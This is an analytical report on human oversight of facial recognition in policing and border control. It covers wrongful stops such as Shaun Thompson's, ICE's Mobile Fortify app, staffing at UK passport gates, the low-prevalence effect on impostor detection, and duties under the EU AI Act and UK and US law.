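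The trials give mixed evidence on whether officers trust the system more after a run of correct alerts. Officers discounted alerts after seeing an error, which suggests that a long run without errors would increase their trust. But in Stratford they accepted every alert before the system had produced a correct one. In laboratory experiments, telling people how accurate an algorithm was had little or inconsistent effect on how far they followed it, though reading a percentage is different from seeing months of correct alerts. To measure the effect directly, a force would have to compare how often the same officers caught false alerts after long and short runs of correct ones.

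If 99.5% of alerts are correct, even careful officers can add little by comparing the images. An officer who caught 60% of the false alerts but also rejected more than about 0.3% of the true ones would make more mistakes than they corrected. Protection for a wrongly matched person therefore depends mainly on how officers approach them, what officers ask, and how readily officers accept evidence that the system is wrong.

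### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge station. He is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols the streets to keep young people away from violence. The system matched him to his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail. The brother was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

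Officers stopped and questioned Thompson. They doubted he was the man on the watchlist but still made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone and they checked his brother's police record. Thompson says the experience left him angry and distressed, and that he fears being misidentified again.

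Thompson did look like his brother, so comparing the two photographs more carefully might not have prevented the stop. His brother was also wanted over a serious allegation, which gave officers a reason to speak to Thompson. But their grounds for an arrest were weaker once they doubted the match, and Thompson's refusal to give fingerprints did not make him more likely to be the wanted man. Before asking for fingerprints, they could have asked whether he had a relative who looked like him and checked the brother's record.

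Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the force. It replaced its policy during the case, and in December 2024 it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. In return, the claimants dropped their challenge to the old policy, under which officers had stopped him. They continued to challenge the new one, arguing that it left officers too much freedom over where to put the cameras and whom to look for.

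The judges dismissed that claim on 21 April 2026. They found that the limits on use, location and watchlists, together with the chain of command, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. According to the High Court's press summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claim concerned only the revised policy and did not question whether that policy was proportionate. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that officers treated Thompson lawfully. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the ruling, that the decision was set to be appealed.

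William Webster, the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, told the New Statesman that police should accept that misidentification will happen and have a system for dealing with it. For street stops, such a system could set out what evidence officers will accept, how long they may keep someone waiting, and who can end the stop. It could also require officers to explain that the software may be wrong and to tell the person how to complain.

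### One officer with a phone

In a mobile check, unlike a live alert, the officer chooses the person before the software searches for a match. If the officer already thinks the person is lying about their name, a similar face on the screen may seem to prove it.

Mobile checks also have advantages. The officer can take a clear photograph at close range, retake it if it is blurred, and ask the person about the result. A correct match can spare someone a trip to a police station to establish who they are. The check can also identify someone who is unconscious.

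British police forces besides South Wales, Gwent and the Metropolitan Police are trying or considering mobile checks. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that Merseyside Police put a facial recognition app on 125 officers' phones in a pilot area in November 2025. Officers may use it only for a legitimate policing purpose and after exhausting other reasonable ways of identifying the person. West Midlands Police have run searches with images from body-worn cameras, and the West Yorkshire and Thames Valley forces have explored the technology.

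The Home Office says it has no plans to introduce mobile checks nationally and leaves the decision to each force, but its February 2026 report describes a planned national face-matching service that could support such checks. Daragh Murray, who co-wrote the 2019 report, objects that forces are adopting the apps before the government has finished deciding what law should govern facial recognition.

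Merseyside's rule that officers must try other methods first is sensible but hard to enforce if only the officer knows which ones they tried. A force could require the officer to record the reason for the search before the camera opens. When the result would lead to an arrest, a colleague elsewhere could compare the photographs without knowing what the first officer decided.

The Romford trials gave an early indication of what can happen when street officers review matches themselves. Their handheld devices showed possible matches ranked by score, including some below the control room's threshold. At the second trial, street officers decided at least five of the stops. Two of the people stopped were wanted and three were not. According to Fussey and Murray, the control room had discarded the three wrong matches.

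One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist. The control room also judged the match not credible, but officers had already stopped him. Five cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a second reviewer is useful only if officers wait for the reviewer's decision.

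### Mobile Fortify

US immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search government databases. Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*, which describes user manuals obtained by the news site 404 Media, reports that agents can see a person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status. The app can also search using fingerprints captured by the phone's camera. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the app's most prominent user, had previously limited facial recognition to ports of entry and child sexual exploitation investigations, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*.

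Accounts conflict on how much weight agents should give a match. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* quotes someone briefed by ICE officials as saying that the agency treats an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. On this account, an officer may ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. This description is second-hand, not a published instruction, and it contradicts the most recent known policy of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from a group of civil liberties organisations, quotes that policy as barring facial recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement. Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups demand DHS shut down ICE's Mobile Fortify app* reports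 that the groups asked DHS to clarify whether the policy still applied.

Treating a match as definitive means assuming both that the face on the screen belongs to the person in the street and that the government's record of that person is correct and up to date. Even a perfect face match can't establish that the record is right. In the Romford trial, the system correctly recognised a man who was no longer wanted. A record could also be out of date for someone who has become a citizen since the photograph was taken.

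The size of the search makes the first conclusion uncertain too. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. If the software searched 200 million of them and wrongly matched only one in 100 million pairs of different people, it would still return two wrong faces on average for someone who wasn't in the database.

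The best argument for ICE's reported position that agents may ignore a birth certificate is that it usually has no photograph, so an agent can't tell whether it belongs to the person holding it. But that is a reason to check the certificate, which is also one of the few pieces of evidence available in the street that doesn't depend on the face.

An account of one court case suggests that a match can influence agents even when they don't consider it definitive. The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent*, a thinly sourced report, describes an agent who testified that he "didn't know" which result for a woman was correct. Agents detained her anyway, citing the "possible match", her use of Spanish and the people she was with.

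US border officials also released an app for state and local police in November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, says this version reportedly gives officers no detailed information about the person, only an instruction to release them or contact ICE. Officers therefore have little basis for judging whether the match is right. By February 2026, the app was no longer available in Google's app store.

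According to EPIC (2025), people can't refuse a scan by the Mobile Fortify app, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. DHS has defended the app by citing "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on access to the data. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. In February, Bloomberg News found that agents were using it across the country.

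## Supervising automated passport gates and border checks

Unlike an immigration agent with a phone, who chooses whom to scan, a passport gate scans everyone who steps up to it, and most of those people never speak to an officer. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) counts 293 gates at 21 British ports. Neal, then the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, was following up his earlier report, *An inspection of ePassport gates* (2022). The two reports show how the officers around the gates are supposed to work and how they work in practice.

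### What the gate checks

The gate reads the passport's printed data page and chip, checks that the document is genuine, and compares a live photograph of the traveller with the image on the chip. Noyes and Hill note that gates should also compare the traveller with the printed photograph, to catch altered passports. British gates also search government watchlists and test whether the face presented to the camera is live, rather than a picture or mask. A traveller who fails any check goes to an officer at the referrals desk.

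That officer never meets an impostor whom the gate has accepted. The Home Office recorded 60 noticed "control breaches" at the gates between 2018 and 2020, in which a passenger got through in error, mostly because a gate had malfunctioned. One officer told Neal's inspectors that, very rarely, a passenger travelling with family got through on a relative's passport. An impostor travelling alone would be much harder to notice, so the low number of recorded breaches is not evidence that the gates stop nearly all impostors.

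The European limit on false positives, one in 1,000, also offers less protection against impostors than it appears to. Testers usually estimate this rate from what Frontex calls "zero-effort" attempts, in which people present their own faces against someone else's record without trying to look like that person. A real impostor can choose the passport of someone they resemble. Shamima Begum, for example, left Britain in 2015 on her older sister's passport. Edakoth and colleagues found that the false positives that pass a strict threshold are also the hardest for people to spot, so having an officer recheck everyone the gate accepts would help less than it seems.

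A morphed passport photograph blends two people's faces so that it resembles both of them. Neither the gate nor an officer can do much about this fraud, because the passport is genuine and the photograph does look like the person carrying it. The best chance to stop it is earlier, when the passport office receives the photograph.

### The officers around the gates

Border Force, the part of the Home Office that checks people entering the UK, divides the work into three jobs. The last column of the table shows what inspectors found at Heathrow, Luton and Stansted airports in May 2023.

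| Job | Main duties | Guidance | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring officer | Watches up to ten gates on a screen | 30 minutes at a time, and never more than an hour | Turns of up to an hour and 45 minutes; one officer reported almost two hours |
| Roving officer | Watches the queue for children at risk, trafficking victims and anyone who needs a closer check | At least two officers when more than ten gates are open | One officer at each airport, even with 30 gates open, and sometimes none |
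| Referrals officer | Checks travellers whom the gates reject | Treat every referral as a possible impostor | One to six officers, mostly alert, but often busy with outdated records |

The monitoring officer's main tasks are to make sure that only one person enters a gate at a time, respond to watchlist matches and report faults. These tasks don't include comparing accepted travellers' faces with their passports, so an agency shouldn't describe the officer as a second check on the software's matches.

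Frontex's 2015 guidelines rule out unsupervised gates. They give three to ten as the typical number of gates one guard can supervise, with an average of five in the countries that had them. Border Force raised its limit from five to ten in 2017, when it automated many of the monitoring officer's decisions. The minutes of ICIBI's *Aviation forum* (2018), a meeting between the inspectorate and the aviation industry, record that ten was out of line with a European standard of six, but that some members wanted each officer to cover more gates. An officer may be able to manage ten gates by responding to alarms and watching for two people entering together, but nobody could compare travellers' faces with their passport photos at ten gates at once.

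Time limits on supervising the gates have been hard to enforce. Frontex recommends a maximum of 30 minutes, or longer if few travellers are arriving, and suggests that officers swap tasks every 20 to 30 minutes. During Neal's first inspection, officers described turns of up to three hours. One found it hard to concentrate after two hours, while another said three or four were fine. The Home Office accepted a recommendation to enforce the one-hour limit and later marked the recommendation as complete because it had reissued the instructions. Inspectors then found officers exceeding the limit at all three airports.

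In its *Response to the re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2024), the Home Office fully accepted five of Neal's six new recommendations and partially accepted the other. It agreed again to the one-hour limit, and also to the minimum of two roving officers, which it had previously left to local managers. It is relying on managers' checks and spot checks to enforce these rules. Login records from the monitoring terminal may already provide a more dependable method. The gates don't work unless an officer has logged in to the terminal, so the records should show how long each turn lasted, provided that officers don't share logins.

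Supervising officers also have to be able to act on what they see. At Heathrow, a referrals officer with neither a radio nor a desk telephone had to deal with a passenger who was the subject of an alert. A colleague called the control room on his mobile phone, and a manager arrived eight minutes later. At Luton, the officers around the gates had radios and could reach one another immediately.

### One impostor in 200 referrals

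Suppose 100,000 people use a set of gates, ten of them are impostors, and the gates refer 2% of the genuine travellers to an officer. Even if the gates stop all ten impostors, they also refer about 2,000 genuine travellers, so only about one referral in 200 is an impostor. This still makes the search much easier, because the rate among all travellers was one in 10,000. But an officer who handles 50 referrals in a shift would meet an impostor only about once every four shifts.

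People miss mismatches more often when mismatches are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed a quarter of the mismatches when half the face pairs showed different people, and nearly half of the mismatches when only a tenth of the pairs did. Later research found the same effect in security professionals.

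The effect can occur without carelessness or any loss of skill. Suppose an officer with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 checks 90 genuine travellers and ten impostors. If the officer is cautious enough to miss only a quarter of the impostors, the formulas for d′ and c imply that the officer will also doubt about 20% of the genuine travellers, making about 21 errors in all. If the officer becomes less cautious and misses half the impostors, the share of genuine travellers doubted falls to 7% and the total number of errors to about 11, but twice as many impostors get through.

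At that miss rate, five of the ten impostors in the example would get past the referrals desk. The true number could be higher, because one in 200 is far rarer than one in ten. It could also be lower, because a border officer knows the possible consequences of missing an impostor and can ask questions as well as compare faces.

Referrals officers also learn from experience that the people rejected by the gate are rarely impostors. In the example, 199 out of 200 are not. Border Force still tells officers in its guidance to assume that each person may be an impostor, and adds that up to 75% of rejections are failures of the face comparison.

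Bad records make this worse. At Luton and Stansted, the gates rejected many EU citizens because Home Office systems still held their unsuccessful applications to stay in Britain, even when a later application had succeeded. If another 2,000 travellers were sent to the desk for that reason, the share of referrals who were impostors would fall from one in 200 to one in 400. Neal's inspectors suggested that these cases might explain why the inspectors never saw officers use Imposter Detection Equipment, a camera and face comparison system at the desk. In the first inspection, officers said that they used it regularly, but the pandemic prevented inspectors from watching them work.

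Officers can now see a code showing why the gate rejected someone, so they can give more attention to failed face comparisons. Managers could once see how many passengers had failed the face check, presented an unreadable document or used the gate incorrectly, but a replacement computer system gave them little more than the total number of referrals. Without a breakdown by cause, they can't tell whether failed face comparisons are becoming more common.

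### Help from an accurate algorithm

Mueller and colleagues tested whether an algorithm's answer helps people find rare mismatches. They used 160 pairs of male faces that reflected the ethnic mix of London, and only 16 pairs showed different people. They used a real algorithm, which got every pair right. They told the participants, all London residents, that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

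Participants rated each pair from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw it again with the algorithm's answer and gave a second rating. In the first experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5. In the second, 56 people saw only whether the algorithm had classified the pair as a match or a mismatch.

The algorithm's answers improved participants' ability to tell the pairs apart by almost the same amount in both experiments. Participants could have achieved 100% accuracy by copying the algorithm, but nobody did. They often overruled it, and their stated trust in AI was unrelated to how much they gained from its help. Those who were better at matching faces unaided also made better use of the answers.

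People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more biased towards answering "same" than people who saw scores, and therefore missed more of the mismatches. This bias was already present in the first 40 pairs, even in the ratings people gave before they saw the algorithm's answer. Their confidence also rose by the same amount for easy and difficult pairs. People who saw scores changed their ratings less when the score was close to the threshold, which is where a real system is most likely to be wrong.

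A third experiment, in which another 111 participants judged the same pairs without any algorithm, complicates the claim that the algorithm biased people. These participants tended to answer "same" more than the people who had seen scores, but did not differ significantly from those who had seen only "match" or "mismatch". The rarity of mismatches may therefore have caused most of this tendency, and the scores may have reduced it. The researchers ran the experiments one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, so differences between the groups of volunteers may have contributed to the results.

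Mueller and colleagues recommend that users always see the similarity score. Carragher and Hancock found that adding a score did not make people more accurate, and Mueller and colleagues found the same, but an officer who is less inclined to answer "same" will miss fewer impostors. The recommendation makes most sense at a staffed desk where the officer uses software to check every traveller. It is less certain to help at a referrals desk, where officers see travellers the software has already rejected, most of whom are not impostors. Because the algorithm made no errors in the study, the results can't show whether a score would help an officer catch one.

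### Four ways to catch more impostors

Software already inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners check. A border agency could do something similar by giving volunteers the passports of people who resemble them, or by showing officers test pairs on a screen. Raising the share of impostors at the desk from one in 200 to one in ten would require adding about 212 test cases to the 2,000 real referrals. That would be expensive, and people in the laboratory still missed nearly half of the mismatches at that rate.

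Test cases are more useful for measurement and feedback. As White and colleagues noted, passport officers rarely find out whether they were right, but with a test case, a supervisor can tell them. The agency could also send volunteers to the gates with lookalikes' passports and measure directly how often they are admitted. A supervisor would have to know who the volunteers were and step in before an officer detained one.

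Random checks of accepted travellers would cover people whom the officers handling referrals never see, but would rarely find an impostor. If the gates accepted two of the ten impostors, a random 1% check would mean stopping about 980 people for a 2% chance of including either one. Checking travellers whose scores were only just above the threshold should work better. A small random sample is still worth keeping as a deterrent, because impostors can't predict whether they will be checked.

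Rotating officers takes few resources, and the rules for it already exist. It reduces tiredness and boredom, but the officer who takes over will see impostors just as rarely. Agencies should enforce their time limits but not expect them to correct the low-prevalence effect.

An independent second review helps more, but it also subjects more genuine travellers to further questions. Suppose that two officers judge each referral separately, and each misses half of the impostors and doubts 7% of the genuine travellers. If a doubt from either officer leads to further questions, the number of genuine travellers questioned rises from about 140 to 270. The number of missed impostors falls from five to two or three if the officers err independently, but stays at five if the same lookalikes fool both. An agency could limit second reviews to failed face comparisons with very low scores. EU law normally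 requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, but allows exemptions for border control.

Test cases should come first among these measures because they can show whether the others work. Deleting obsolete records would also help and would spare many genuine travellers a wait.

### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps with an electronic record for non-EU citizens who make short visits. The EU began to phase it in on 12 October 2025 and set 10 April 2026 as the date for full operation at the Schengen area's external borders. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/2226, which created the system, visitors register a facial image and, if they are 12 or older, four fingerprints. On later trips, an officer or a gate can compare the visitor with this record as well as with the passport.

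A fingerprint search gives officers a way to detect impostors that doesn't depend on their skill with faces. If someone has registered under one name and returns with another person's passport, the search can find the earlier record. But if an officer accepts an impostor at the first registration, the system stores the impostor's face and fingerprints under the passport owner's name, and later comparisons will confirm the wrong identity. The officer's check therefore matters most on the first visit, when queues are also likely to be longest because registration takes time.

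Travellers can enter some of their details at a self-service kiosk before they reach the border guard. EU rules require a guard to supervise kiosks and gates and to watch for fraud or misuse. If the face comparison fails, the guard can check fingerprints instead.

### Face comparison at US airports

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photographs arriving travellers and compares each photograph with a gallery of images the government already holds, usually of the people expected on that flight. This is a small one-to-many search. If the software wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different people, a search of 300 passengers would have about a 0.3% chance of producing a false match.

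At most arrival desks, an officer meets the traveller whether or not the software finds a match. The officer can therefore catch a false positive, which a British referrals officer can't. But the officer sees a long series of correct matches, much like Mueller and colleagues' participants, and may come to accept matches too readily. When the software finds no match, the officer checks the travel documents by hand and may take fingerprints. For departures, airline staff often run the camera at the boarding gate instead, and look at the passport if matching fails.

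A Department of Homeland Security rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 allows CBP to photograph all non-citizens when they enter or leave the country. The department expected to need three to five years to extend the system to every commercial airport and seaport, so in 2026 procedures still vary between departure points.

### Asking for an officer

A traveller's right to a manual check depends on the country, and it doesn't always include a right to avoid facial recognition. US citizens can decline the photograph and ask an officer to inspect their passport, but the 2025 rule gives non-citizens no general right to do the same. Visitors to the Schengen area may be able to see a guard instead of using a kiosk, but the guard will collect the same biometric data, and those who refuse can't enter.

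British travellers can choose a staffed desk. Officers at Glasgow told Neal's inspectors that they encouraged people to use the gates but couldn't force them, and that older passengers were often less confident with the technology. When Neal wrote his first report, only three sites had a wider gate for wheelchair users, with one gate each, and at the others, wheelchair users had to use the medical assistance desk. Most staffed desks also have the camera for detecting impostors, so an officer there may still run a face comparison.

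Genuine travellers who are falsely rejected at the gate usually have to queue again and answer some questions. At Frontex's maximum rate of 5%, this would happen to 5,000 of every 100,000 travellers. The delay can be longer if the problem is an old immigration record. At Luton, officers often had to detain such passengers briefly while they made enquiries.

An officer who clears one of these travellers should also try to find out why the gate rejected them, because it is likely to reject them again on their next trip if the cause isn't fixed. Someone whose passport photograph no longer resembles them may need a new passport, while someone with an obsolete record needs the Home Office to delete it. Travellers registered in the Entry/Exit System have a legal right to ask for inaccurate data to be corrected, but they may not know that a wrong record is causing the problem unless the officer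 tells them.

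## Who is responsible for oversight

An officer at a passport gate can clear a traveller whom the software has wrongly rejected, but cannot change the match threshold, replace the algorithm or decide how many gates a colleague must watch. A police reviewer working from a candidate list has similarly limited authority. Other people make those decisions, often months earlier, and an agency should be able to name those people.

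### Who should decide what

Baum and Laux point out that people can correct a system at different times. A commander can suspend a live deployment. An auditor who reads last month's searches can only improve later ones. Whoever sets the threshold or the list of permitted uses restricts the system's decisions in advance. An agency needs people in all of these positions because an auditor, for example, can't stop an officer who is about to make an arrest.

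The table sets out a reasonable allocation for a police force.

| Decision | Who should make it | What they need to know | Time and authority they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the system | Chief officer, with technical and legal advice | What the force will use it for, and its error rates on similar images | Time for a trial; power to reject a supplier that refuses independent tests |
| Testing it | People who answer to neither the buyer nor the supplier | Test design, statistics and how reviewers work | Access to the software and to images with known answers; power to publish a bad result |
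| Setting the threshold | A named senior officer, on the testers' advice | Both error rates for each group, and how many errors reviewers catch | Power to keep the setting when investigators want more leads |
| Authorising a use | An officer outside the operation or investigation | The purpose, the law and the less intrusive alternatives | Time to question the application; power to refuse it |
| Reviewing matches | Someone who has passed a realistic matching test | Image quality and the limits of the software | Enough time for each case; freedom to report no match |
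| Making an arrest | The arresting officer | The independent evidence and the weaknesses of the match | Time for enquiries; freedom to decline |
| Hearing complaints | Staff outside the operational unit | The full record of the search or alert | Power to obtain logs, correct records and offer redress |
| Stopping the system | The commander for one deployment, the chief officer for the force | Error reports as they come in | Power to act at once |

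People who benefit from more matches shouldn't control the settings. In 2024, police chiefs gave way to complaints about lost leads and reversed the stricter threshold on the national database. An officer who had the testers' results and wasn't responsible for detection rates would have found it easier to keep the stricter threshold.

Managers also decide how much time reviewers have. Two British forces each made more than 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per request, 25,000 requests take about 4,200 hours, which is full-time work for two or three people. If a force gives that work to one officer who also has other duties, the officer cannot review every request carefully.

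The agency should decide in advance how many errors will stop the system, so that a commander doesn't have to argue about it during an operation. In 2024–25, one in 208 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts was false. At that rate, if errors occur independently, 100 alerts would include three or more false ones only about 1% of the time. Three false alerts in 100 would therefore be a sensible trigger for suspending a deployment and looking for a fault.

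An arrest needs a different rule, because under UK law a superior's order isn't enough to justify one. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion, which can come from a colleague's information. An investigator who asks a patrol to arrest someone should therefore tell the officers that the name came from a face search and what other evidence supports it.

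Under the College of Policing guidance, a force combines the application, the written authority and the closing report into one record of each live deployment. The record covers the legal basis, the watchlist, the safeguards, the outcomes and any problems, so someone investigating a complaint can see who decided what. Oversight of retrospective searches is less organised. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that Greater Manchester Police had not defined roles for using the technology, and LBC reports that seven forces had not appointed an auditor.

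### Responsibility for a wrongful stop

In February 2019, plain-clothes officers in Romford took a 14-year-old boy by the wrists. They had stopped him before the control room rejected the match.

The control room got the comparison right. The officers are responsible for acting before they heard its decision, and for how they treated a child when they could have asked him his name. The commander is responsible for whether officers had to wait for that decision. The commander could have foreseen the problem, because in Soho two months earlier an officer had left the van and stopped a man while a colleague was still comparing the images.

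Whoever configured the system set the threshold at 0.55 and let the officers' handheld devices show faces with even lower scores. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented the alert, but it would have protected the boy only if it had also applied to the devices. Under the allocation in the table, the authorising officer would also have to explain why the deployment went ahead before these faults were fixed.

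If the boy's family sued over an unlawful stop, they could claim against the force's chief officer, who is liable under the Police Act 1996 for unlawful acts that officers commit in the course of their duties. The family wouldn't have to prove which earlier decision caused the stop. But the force wouldn't learn what to change just by paying compensation, and if an inquiry looked only at who took hold of the boy, the threshold and the devices would stay as they were.

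### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. A police force that buys facial recognition software is normally the deployer. Most of the relevant duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (reprinted in full in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated answer too readily. Awareness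 may not be enough, because when Fysh and Bindemann told people to disregard an algorithm's labels, the labels still affected their answers.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. The deployer can't act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer is less likely to catch an error.

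The two-person rule applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law exempts them because the rule would be disproportionate. Staff time is a weak reason to exempt database searches. British police make about 300,000 search requests a year. If a second review took ten minutes, checking every one would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 full-time staff for the whole country. The case for an exemption is stronger for live alerts, where the person may walk away before a second check is finished.

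Under Article 26, a police force, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to people with the right competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A force should keep them longer, since a defendant may not ask for the candidate list until the case is close to trial.

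When police use a retrospective search to look for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires approval from a court or an administrative authority with binding powers, which they must request beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence, so many ordinary searches of CCTV images would not go before a judge. In either case, police cannot make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the search result alone.

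### Bans, exclusions and dates

Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, preventing a serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

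Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, police may use live facial recognition in public spaces only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. London's deployments, which search for an average of about 15,500 people at a time, would be hard to fit within that limit. Article 5 also bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV.

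Most passport gate checks fall outside the high-risk class. The Act excludes biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, and its border control category excludes checks of travel documents. A gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo on the passport's chip therefore doesn't need to meet Article 14. If the same gate also searched a watchlist by face, that search could be high-risk because its purpose is to identify the person, so an agency has to classify each function separately.

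This exclusion is reasonable if the main danger is mass surveillance, since the traveller knows about the comparison and has claimed an identity. But it also means that the Act's oversight rules do not cover cases where the gate accepts an impostor and no officer then examines them. Data protection law and border agencies' own standards still apply.

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to police and border uses from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, regulators cannot enforce Article 14, so a force that says it complies is describing its preparations.

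### The Bridges judgment

British courts have considered whether a human check is enough. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over two live deployments at which he believed cameras had scanned his face. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully because its policies gave officers too much freedom over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and because its data protection assessment was inadequate.

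The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, under which public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it relied partly on a person reviewing each match before anyone acted. The court found this insufficient because the duty concerns how a public body makes its decisions, so a later check can't replace an enquiry into bias. The court also reasoned that people make mistakes, particularly when they identify others.

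The supplier had refused to disclose details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The judges accepted that a company might have reasons for this, but held that a police force can't pass its equality duty on to a supplier. A force should therefore secure the right to test the software before it signs a contract.

In *Bridges*, the court required the police to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. It didn't find that the software was biased, or require proof that it wasn't. Forces now have the National Physical Laboratory's results for the algorithm used on the national database, but the laboratory didn't test whether reviewers correct the algorithm's errors, which are more common for some demographic groups than others. Under the reasoning in *Bridges*, a force can't make up for the missing test by pointing out that two people look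 at every match.

### Meaningful human involvement

British data protection law has a separate rule for decisions based solely on automated processing, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines as those taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Police can't make a significant decision about someone this way using biometric data unless the person explicitly consents or a law requires or authorises it.

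An officer who compares the two faces, considers other information and feels free to reject the match would probably meet this test, but probably not one who approves every alert because the device has already reported a match. The law sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum approval rate, so a regulator would have to look at how the officer works.

This rule guards against a person who merely approves the software's output, but not against one who tries hard and gets it wrong. The Australian passport staff in the candidate-list experiment could reject every face and took a real part in each decision, but they were right on only 48% of the lists.

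### The law that Britain has promised

The UK has no act of Parliament specifically on police facial recognition. Forces rely on the common law, general legislation, codes and their own policies. In November 2026, after a consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised a statute with specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies. The statute would create one independent body to take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies.

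The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police technology would need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A legal code of practice would set rules for every force. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

Live facial recognition would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that police use it only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. If the final law used those words, they might restrict very little, because with 15,000 people on a watchlist, an officer could believe this of almost any busy street in London. How much they restrict police would depend largely on whether officers need information about particular people or only a general expectation that someone on the list will pass.

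The government plans to include the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament by 17 November 2026, according to *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. He had also seen police forces run live deployments in different ways.

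### Three American states and an Australian pledge

The United States has no general federal law on police facial recognition, and the states that regulate it focus on different stages of its use. Washington's 2020 law focuses on human review. When a government agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects, a trained person with authority to change those decisions must review them. The agency must also test the system in realistic conditions before using it and tell criminal defendants about its use before trial. Police generally need a warrant for live identification or continuous tracking, except in an emergency.

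Under Massachusetts's 2020 police reform law, officers generally need a court order before a facial recognition search, and must send a written request to the state police, the vehicle registry or the FBI. They don't need the order in an emergency or to identify a dead person. The judge considers whether the information would be relevant to an investigation. Because this review happens before there is a match, it restricts unnecessary searches but doesn't identify false matches.

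Maryland's 2024 law limits searches to listed serious crimes. Under the law, a match can't by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, so police need independent evidence. Washington also has a rule against relying on a match alone. Maryland's approach gives the most direct protection against a wrongful arrest, provided that courts don't count a photo line-up as independent evidence. Detroit's settlement bars its own police from counting a line-up that way.

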